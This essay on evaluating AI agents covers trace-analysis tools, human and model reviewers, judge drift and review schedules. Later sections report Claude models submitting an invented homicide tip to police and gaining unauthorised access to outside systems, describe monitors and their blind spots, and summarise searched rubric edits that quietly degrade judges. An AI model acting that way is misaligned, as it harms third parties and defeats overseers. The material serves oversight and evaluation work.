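Some patterns show up only when hundreds of traces are compared, which is hard for a person to do. *Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath et al., 2026) describes a system built for this. Some of its agents read a sample of traces and propose hypotheses. Others each test one hypothesis on every trace. The final report includes only the hypotheses that passed, each with a count, examples and a suggested fix.

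One finding concerned an agent that answered expert-level exam questions. Of the 112 wrong answers where it had used Python, 94 came from code that ran without errors but implemented the wrong mathematical model. The agent missed this because its cross-checks tested whether the calculation was consistent, not whether the mathematical model was right. Someone reading a few of these traces might have noticed the problem but could not have known that it accounted for most of the failures. However, the count of 94 relies on an AI model's judgement of each trace, and Manglik and colleagues could confirm only the 112 from the recorded data.

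To test whether such reports are useful, the researchers gave them to software engineers who build agents. Each engineer had 1.5 hours to improve a spreadsheet agent, or 2 hours to improve an agent that does long professional tasks. Half the engineers received a report from Insights Generator, and the other half received one from a simpler system in which Claude Code divides the work among several subagents. The engineers didn't know which system had produced their report.

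| Agent | Engineers per group | Unmodified agent | After the simpler system's report | After the Insights Generator report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets | 6 | 27.0% | 43.2% | 57.4% |
| Professional tasks | 8 | 19.4% | 18.4% | 20.5% |

On the spreadsheet tasks, the engineers with the Insights Generator report did clearly better than the other group, and a difference that large would be unlikely by chance (*p* = 0.016), even with six people in each group. On the professional tasks, the difference was two percentage points and could well have been chance.

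The improvement over the unmodified agent is less certain, because the paper is inconsistent about which model ran the spreadsheet agent. One part names GPT-5.2, but the detailed description of the study says the engineers' versions ran on Claude Opus 4.6. With Opus 4.6, the unmodified agent passed 44% of a smaller set of tasks. If the unmodified agent's 27% came from the weaker GPT-5.2, much of the apparent 30-point gain came from changing models. Measured against 44%, the gain would be about 13 points with the Insights Generator report and nothing with the other report. The comparison between the two groups of engineers would still hold.

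The study also can't show whether a model's report is better than reading the traces, because no group spent the same 90 minutes reading them without a report. Everyone in a group also received the same report, so the result may reflect one good report and one mediocre one.

The reports looked less valuable in a further experiment, in which a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly revised the spreadsheet agent without human help. With Insights Generator reports, the pass rate rose from 41–44% to 84%, but it still reached 78% when the coding agent was given neither traces nor a report. Most of the improvement therefore came from the coding agent's prior knowledge of building such systems. On the professional tasks, Manglik and colleagues say the reports raised the number solved from about 31 of 144 to 42, but that is the best of several rounds, chosen using the test results. When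 they chose the round using separate validation tasks, as a real team would have to, the number was 28, slightly worse than the unmodified agent.

Manglik and colleagues used a model judge for some of their other results. Claude Opus 4.6, which also powered the systems under comparison, read pairs of reports and chose the better one. Insights Generator won 76% of its comparisons on two benchmarks, and the runner-up won 61%. GPT-5.4 ranked the systems in much the same order, so favouritism towards Claude's own writing is unlikely to explain the result. But when the researchers removed findings that the cited traces did not support, the judges chose the longer, unfiltered version in 13 of 16 comparisons. A team that used such a judge to choose between reports could end up with the one that contained more false findings.

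Twelve experts saw almost no difference between the two main systems. They rated 23 individual findings on a scale from 1 to 5, and the averages were 4.25 for Insights Generator and 4.22 for the simpler system.

### The limits of human reviewers

Those twelve experts also barely agreed with one another. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.10. The average of all twelve ratings was more reliable than any one person's, but few teams can get twelve experts to rate each finding. One person's ratings can also be inconsistent, as the Duke researchers' two ratings of the same idea showed.

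The experts did not read all the traces either. The 250 traces were in a file of about 6,000 lines, and each expert had about two hours for all 23 findings. Their instructions were to check claims with a coding assistant instead of reading from beginning to end. This was sensible, but it meant that even the human check on a model's findings depended partly on another model. Cemri and colleagues' annotators did read their much longer traces, but few product teams would put in that many hours more than once.

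Fatigue is harder to assess. A manager who judges 100 conversations in an hour may well be less careful by the end. One way to check is to repeat ten traces from the start of the session near the end and compare the verdicts. If the later verdicts are more lenient, the manager could label the same ten again the next morning. Going back to the original verdicts would suggest tiredness, while staying lenient would suggest something more like criteria drift.

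Reviewers can also lack the knowledge to see a failure. Chirkova and colleagues told annotators to skip outputs they weren't competent to judge, which made the labels more reliable but removed the cases where a model might have helped most. When such cases stay in, the human answer can be the wrong one, as happened with physics calculations in *TheoPhysEval*. If the researchers had treated the human solutions as final, the model would have lost marks for being right, and a judge tuned to those solutions would have learned to reject correct answers.

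The disputes in physics were easier to settle because they were about a calculation, which someone could check step by step. Checking a step that a model has identified usually takes less skill and time than solving the whole problem. A dispute about whether a refund message is too curt can't be settled this way, because it depends on what the shop and its customers want. The case for treating one person's unaided verdict as the standard is weaker the more a task resembles the physics problems.

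### A person first, then an agent

Since people and models have different weaknesses, it makes sense to use both. *Automating Error Analysis* (Husain, 2026) describes one way to do this, which Shankar demonstrated. The method uses a "skill", a set of instructions for a coding agent such as Claude Code, which she and Husain publish. The agent studies the data and builds a small web page for reading traces. It then groups similar traces and picks examples from each group, so the reviewer sees a variety.

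The reviewer reads a trace and writes a note. As Husain and Shankar explain, the agent watches the notes file. After each new note, it updates the list of failure modes and searches for traces that resemble the failure or differ from those already reviewed. It also checks earlier traces for each new pattern. If the refund manager writes "told her the money was coming, but the payment call had returned an error", the agent might find thirty more conversations that ended cheerfully despite a failed payment call. It could also bring up a conversation with a refused refund, because the manager hasn't seen one yet.

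This is a form of active learning, a machine learning technique in which the software chooses which examples a person should label next. The reviewer still accepts or rejects each suggestion, and Husain and Shankar want the reviewer to correct the agent when it misapplies a criterion. The agent suggests no failures during the first 30 traces, because the manager might otherwise start looking for the kinds of failure it suggests and overlook one that takes knowledge of the shop to recognize.

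A 2025 article on Husain's website suggested using a model to organise the reviewer's notes and match them to existing failure modes, but warned against leaving it to read and annotate the traces alone. The current advice also allows a model to search for new failures, provided that a person has read traces first and checks the results.

Research on human review partly supports the worry about bias. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues studied people who reviewed AI suggestions. Their existing attitude towards AI was the best predictor of whether they caught the errors, and it mattered more than the AI's performance. People also accepted more mistakes when correcting them took more effort. In *Build AI Systems for Discernment, Not Approval*, Ortmann Lee (2026) describes an experiment at the Duolingo English Test, an online language exam, which showed that human review can amplify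 an AI system's false signals, but argues that redesigning the review process can restore independent judgement.

Given these findings, accepting a suggestion on the review page should take the same effort as rejecting it. If the manager can accept with one click but has to write an explanation to reject, too many false suggestions will probably get through. The page could also hide the suggestion until the manager has recorded a verdict, though this would save less time.

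The findings are mostly about people accepting wrong suggestions. They are weaker evidence for the other half of Husain and Shankar's worry, that suggestions stop people from noticing failures that weren't suggested. Reading 30 random traces unaided first also protects the manager's judgement mainly on common failures, because the manager will still first see many of the rarer ones as suggestions.

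The shop can measure how much the agent adds. Suppose it gives the agent the 100 traces the manager has already read, without the manager's labels. The agent flags 36, and the manager checks them and accepts 28 as real failures. Of those 28, 24 were among the original 34 and four are new.

| | Found by the manager | Missed by the manager | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by the agent | 24 | 4 | 28 |
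| Missed by the agent | 10 | unknown | |
| Total | 34 | | |

The manager had found 24 of the 28 real failures that the agent found, or 86%, while the agent found 24 of the manager's 34, or 71%. If the manager also found 86% of all the failures, there would be about 34 / 0.86 = 40 in total. Together they found 38, which would leave about two that both missed. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by catching animals twice and counting how many appear in both catches.

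The estimate of two is probably too low, because it assumes that the two readings are independent. A failure that is obvious to the manager is often obvious to the agent too, and both can miss a subtle one. Even so, this comparison would show the shop whether the agent finds failures that the manager misses. In this example, relying on either of them alone would be a mistake.

### Deciding which failures matter

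In Husain's trial, Anthropic's tool did well at finding problems but moved straight to choosing which one to evaluate. It listed several possible failures, recommended an evaluation of the rules for transferring calls, and prompted Husain and Flath to pick. They hadn't read the conversations yet, so they couldn't tell whether this failure was real or important. They accepted the recommendation because they expected a typical user to do the same. The tool then built a single evaluation that checked for four different failures at once.

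Fox (2026), in *Inside 847 Production Clinical AI Notes*, similarly distinguishes finding a difference between an AI-written medical note and the conversation from judging whether that difference matters. Omitting a remark about an allergy, for example, matters more than omitting one about the weather. Fox argues that this judgment depends on expert knowledge that is partly unspoken and changes from case to case. Fox works for Composo, a company with an interest in capturing such knowledge, but the argument is plausible.

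A good model would rank an allergy above the weather. It could also rank many of the shop's failures sensibly by counting them and looking up how much money each one cost. But it can't work out from the traces that the shop has just promised a regulator to pass on every injury report within an hour, that the refund desk is about to lose half its staff, or that the owner would rather pay a few undeserved refunds than argue with customers. A more capable model would be no better at inferring these facts about the shop.

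Somebody can write many of these facts down, and they may also exist in records the model hasn't seen. Yang (2026), in *How to Build Better AI Evals with Claude Code in 5 Steps*, describes Husain and Shankar's audit of the checks Yang had built for an AI system that helps produce a podcast. They found plenty of rules written in advance, such as a length of 240 to 330 characters for each takeaway, but almost no checks based on actual failures. They suggested running the system on at least a dozen past interviews and comparing the results with Yang's final edits, since each edit shows something Yang wanted that the system hadn't delivered. The shop has similar evidence in the replies its staff rewrote and the refunds they reversed.

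With this information, a model could probably make a good first ranking. But some preferences don't exist yet, because people work out part of what they want while they read. The manager may not have an opinion about a reply that promises the money "soon" until the tenth customer writes back to ask when. So far, models haven't been a good substitute for this kind of reading. In Szymanski and colleagues' study, models mostly turned features of the answers they saw into criteria, whereas people often responded to something wrong or missing.

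The other two jobs also depend on both ability and information. The judges in *Time to REFLECT* missed planted errors that were there to be found, which is a limit on ability, and newer models may already do better. But a model that passes a polite refusal may have understood it and not have been told that the shop promises refunds in such cases. When grouping failures, the models of 2025 were inconsistent even when they had explained them correctly. A better model should be more consistent, but it will still need to be told which repairs the team can make before it can decide whether two login problems belong together.

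The shop has little reason to make the manager search thousands of conversations for failures alone. An agent can search all 5,000, and the manager can check the failures it finds and read a random sample of the conversations it didn't flag. A model can also propose the groups, which the manager and an engineer can rearrange by the repairs needed. The ranking needs someone who knows what the shop has promised and can decide whose interests come first when customers and the business want different things. Reading 30 conversations first would take that person about 20 minutes.

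## When must people read again after the checks are running?

The shop now runs two automated checks, the code that compares order numbers and the handover judge. The judge's measured error rates apply only to the versions of the judge and agent that were tested, and to the customers of that period. If any of these changes, the error rates can change too, while the judge keeps producing verdicts as before.

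### New customers and new requests

Suppose again that the judge caught 36 of the 38 test failures in which a customer asked for a person, but only 4 of the 12 in which a product had injured someone. If the shop starts to sell power tools, injury cases might rise from a quarter of missed handovers to half. The true positive rate would then fall from 80% to about 64%, even though the judge had not changed.

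The shop would probably mistake this for progress. If the agent still missed a handover in 9.3% of conversations, the judge would flag about 10.5% of all conversations, down from 12%. With the old error rates, the correction formula turns 10.5% into an estimated failure rate of 7.3%, so the manager would report an improvement of two percentage points even though the agent had not improved.

New customers can also bring requests that no check covers. In December, the agent may turn away people who want to return gifts because they have no order number. The order check doesn't run because there is no refund, and the judge passes the conversation unless the customer asks for a person or reports an injury.

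### New versions of the system

A change to the agent can have the same effect. Suppose the shop lets the agent offer vouchers, and the agent starts offering them to customers who are entitled to a refund. Both checks pass these conversations. The number of refunds for the wrong order may even fall, because the agent now makes fewer refunds.

Evaluations can also become less informative as models improve. Once an agent passes nearly every task, a large improvement can raise the score only slightly. Anthropic gives the example of Qodo, a code-review company that was initially unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5. Qodo's evaluations gave the model a single attempt at each coding problem, so they did not capture its gains on longer and more complex tasks. The company then built a new evaluation in which the model worked as an agent.

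### New wording in the rubric

Teams often edit a judge's prompt to settle an ambiguity or reduce false alarms. They run the new version on labelled examples and adopt it if its verdicts match people's labels at least as often as the old version's did. *When Rubrics Backfire*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, shows that an edit can pass this test and still make the judge much worse on other material. It calls the effect "rubric-induced preference drift" and reports that accuracy fell by up to 27.9%.

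*Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (Ding, Pang and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version of the same study, gives the details. A judge read two answers and picked the more helpful or less harmful one, and the researchers counted how often its choice matched people's. They validated each rubric on a benchmark dataset, then used it on a different target dataset. These are the results on the target data for the main judge, Qwen3-14B.

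| Benchmark and target data | Original rubric | Rubric refined on the benchmark only | Rubric from a search for harmful edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, Ultra-Real | 61.9% | 60.4% | 52.4% |
| Helpfulness, Ultra-Creative | 59.1% | 58.2% | 54.5% |
| Harmlessness, SafeRLHF-RMB | 82.6% | 85.0% | 54.7% |
| Harmlessness, Anthropic-SafeRLHF | 69.8% | 65.1% | 62.7% |

The headline figure is the fall of 27.9 percentage points in the third row, from 82.6% to 54.7%, where guessing would give 50%. The same edit raised benchmark accuracy from 68.6% to 70.6%, so a team that looked only at the benchmark would have adopted it.

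A fall of that size is unlikely to happen by accident, because a program had searched for edits that kept the benchmark score up while lowering accuracy on the target. Ordinary refinement on the benchmark lowered accuracy much less, by at most 4.7 points across three judge models, and sometimes raised it.

The harmful edits were also hard to recognise. In blind comparisons, people and models tended to prefer the edited rubrics to the original. In one case, an edited rubric favoured short answers so strongly that the judge chose a minimal reply over a more informative one. Validating on a second benchmark reduced the fall in the first row of the table from 9.5 points to 4.3, but did not change the 27.9-point fall.

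The shop therefore can't approve a new judge prompt just because it reads well and passes the old test. As an easy extra precaution, it can run the old and new prompts on the same 5,000 conversations and read those where the verdict changed. If the manager has added "ignore short delays" to reduce false alarms, the changed verdicts would quickly show whether the judge now ignores delays after an injury. The same comparison works when the shop moves the judge to a different model. It also shows how much of a change in the failure rate comes from the new judge and how much from the agent.

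### An agent tuned to its judge

The shop's engineers will use the judge to improve the agent, trying new instructions and keeping the versions that get fewer flags. Some of those versions will hand over more reliably, but others will fail in ways the judge misses. For example, an agent might log every handover correctly but send it to a queue that nobody watches.

The effect is easiest to see if the shop builds the judge into the agent, so that the agent runs the judge before closing a conversation and hands over whenever the judge flags it. In 5,000 conversations, missed handovers fall from an estimated 466 to the 93 that the judge doesn't flag. This is a real improvement, although the shop also gets about 227 unnecessary handovers.

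But if the shop then grades the new conversations with the same judge, it will find no failures, assuming the judge repeats its verdicts. The correction formula gives an impossible failure rate of −6.7%, so the shop can at least tell that the old error rates no longer apply. It can't tell this from the labelled test set, where the judge still scores 80% and 95% because those conversations came from the old agent.

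Dietz (2026) argues in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System* that something similar is happening in information retrieval, the field that studies search engines and systems that answer questions from documents they find. Researchers first show that a judge agrees with people about existing systems. Developers then build similar judges into new systems, for example to reorder search results or filter training data. The outputs of these systems have already satisfied one judge, so the earlier agreement with people no longer shows that a similar judge can rank the new systems fairly. Companies and researchers may then adopt worse systems because they score better.

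Dietz compares this to BM25, an older formula for ranking documents. If researchers defined the relevant documents as the top 20 in a BM25 ranking, BM25 would get a perfect score without being a perfect search method. Dietz argues that using several judges or varying their prompts would not help for long, because developers can build those measures into their systems too. Dietz instead proposes collecting fresh human judgments on current systems in every development cycle.

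This is a short position paper with no new data, but earlier experiments support parts of the argument. Several systems did better with human graders when a judge reordered their search results. Dietz cites five studies, including two that Dietz co-wrote, for the claim that a judge becomes unreliable when it grades a system that uses a similar judge. Some of the five concern the related but slightly different problem of models favouring their own writing.

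The field-wide spiral is still only an argument. The paper doesn't measure how many systems now contain judges, or identify a worse system that people adopted because a judge preferred it. Dietz also expects judges to stop being able to tell the best systems apart, but presents this as a claim for others to test. The shop doesn't need to settle the wider question, because its own agent and judge can adapt to each other whatever the rest of the field does.

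### A false tip that took ten weeks to find

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes cases in which Claude models took unintended actions on real websites. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model was supposed to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. Its instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and entering personal data, among other things, but not submitting forms.

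The model sent the tip on 18 July, and Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days later. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October. They found that the tip had been marked as spam and had never reached investigators, so the direct harm was small. The police still called the two-month delay "unacceptable". Until Anthropic discovered the tip, it had no reason to correct the instructions or warn anyone, and a less obvious tip could have wasted investigators' time.

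Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers cases where Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. An AI agent first searched about 141,000 transcripts, and Anthropic identified three incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Anthropic noticed this set in August while gathering material to share with METR, and it contained a fourth incident, from January.

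Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and then had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Anthropic published that result on 9 September, nearly three weeks before it discovered the tip. Anthropic considers the tip much less serious, so the search didn't necessarily fail. But a search for break-ins can cover a huge number of transcripts without bringing an invented police tip to anyone's attention.

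Anthropic now does some of its checking while a model acts, instead of afterwards on old transcripts. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from August, describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also ran automated monitors over transcripts from its recent evaluations. The model that sent the tip was supposed to have web access, so a monitor for unexpected access would probably not have flagged it.

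By October, Anthropic had built further tools, which blocked all the cases in its report in its tests. Blocking those cases is a reasonable minimum, but it doesn't show how well the tools catch behaviour nobody has seen yet. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

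Reading a few random transcripts each week would almost certainly have missed one false tip among millions. Reading would probably have been more useful when the test was new. *AI Evals* recommends spending half an hour reading 20 to 50 outputs after any significant change. If the model often submitted forms, someone who read the first 50 runs could have noticed the gap in the instructions.

### How often should people read?

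The two main guides recommend different amounts of reading.

| | *AI Evals* | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Full review | At least 100 fresh traces in each cycle, typically every two to four weeks | No fixed interval; "dig deeper as needed" |
| Between full reviews | 10 to 20 traces a week, mainly unusual ones | A sample of transcripts every week, with no number given |
| Extra reviews | After new features, prompt updates, model switches, major repairs, incidents, surges in complaints and shifts in metrics | Constant sorting of user feedback |
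| New and mature systems | Weekly analysis until the failures settle down; perhaps monthly after that | Only occasional human review once the graders are robust |

Anthropic's last entry concerns how often people should check the graders' verdicts, which is separate from the weekly reading it advises for finding problems in the product. Both guides base their advice on experience, and neither compares teams that followed different schedules. The figures are useful defaults, but a team should read more often if its product changes every day or its failures could hurt someone.

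If the shop handles about 5,000 conversations a month, the manager could read 100 random ones each month and do an extra review after any of the events in the table. A sudden fall in the share of flagged conversations should also prompt a review, because the judge may have stopped detecting the failure. Between full reviews, the manager could read 20 conversations a week, half of them unusual or flagged and half random, which takes 12 minutes at 36 seconds each.

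The random conversations are necessary because the flagged ones can't show what the judge missed. Suppose the engineers have tuned the agent and the judge now flags only 6% of conversations. The correction formula puts the failure rate at 1.3%. If that were right, 100 random conversations that the judge had passed would contain about 0.3 missed handovers on average. If the manager reads 100 of them and finds six missed handovers, the judge's old error rates are clearly wrong.

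Reading ten random conversations a week is still a slow way to discover a new problem. A failure that affects 5% of conversations has a 40% chance of appearing in the first week's ten and an 87% chance of appearing within four weeks. In those four weeks, it will have affected about 250 customers. A failure that affects 1% has only a 33% chance of appearing within four weeks, so the shop still needs targeted searches.

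### When to relabel

Old labels can become wrong when the shop changes its policy. If the shop decides that a person must also take over when a customer threatens legal action, some conversations that passed under the old rule should now fail. The manager can search the labelled set for such threats and relabel only those conversations. Labels also need to be updated this way when a failure mode is redefined.

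The manager's standard can also change through criteria drift, even when the policy stays the same. Relabelling ten old traces in each full review, with the first verdicts hidden, would help reveal this.

Labels that are still correct can also come from an old version of the agent, so the judge needs a test on fresh traces after any major change to the agent or to the judge. The monthly sample of 100 random conversations can give the first warning. At the old failure rate, it would include about nine missed handovers. If the judge still caught 80% of them, it would overlook five or more of the nine only about 2% of the time, so a result that bad would justify a full test.

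The manager shouldn't fill the new test set with failures that the judge flagged. The judge has already caught all of those, so its true positive rate would look close to 100%. Some of the failures have to come from random reading, complaints or another search method.

### When to retire a check

A check that always passes provides little new information. *AI Evals* suggests running such a check less often or retiring it, and dropping expensive judges sooner than cheap code checks. Anthropic prefers to reuse these evaluations. Once an agent passes nearly all the tasks that used to be difficult, those tasks "graduate" to a regression suite, which the team runs continuously to make sure old abilities don't break. The team then needs harder tasks to measure improvement.

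Test scores are hard to compare over time when the set of tests keeps changing, so *AI Evals* recommends also tracking long-term progress with business measures, such as how many customers leave. The shop could track the share of customers who write again about the same refund.

Before retiring the handover judge, the manager should find out why it has stopped flagging anything. The agent may have improved, the judge may have broken, or the agent may now fail in a way the judge misses. Running the judge on the 50 known failures in the old test set would show whether it still catches them. Reading 100 random conversations would help show whether customers still get stuck. If both results are good, the shop could run the judge only before major releases, in case a new model brings the failure back. The order check costs almost nothing to run, so the shop can leave it on even if it never blocks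 another payment.
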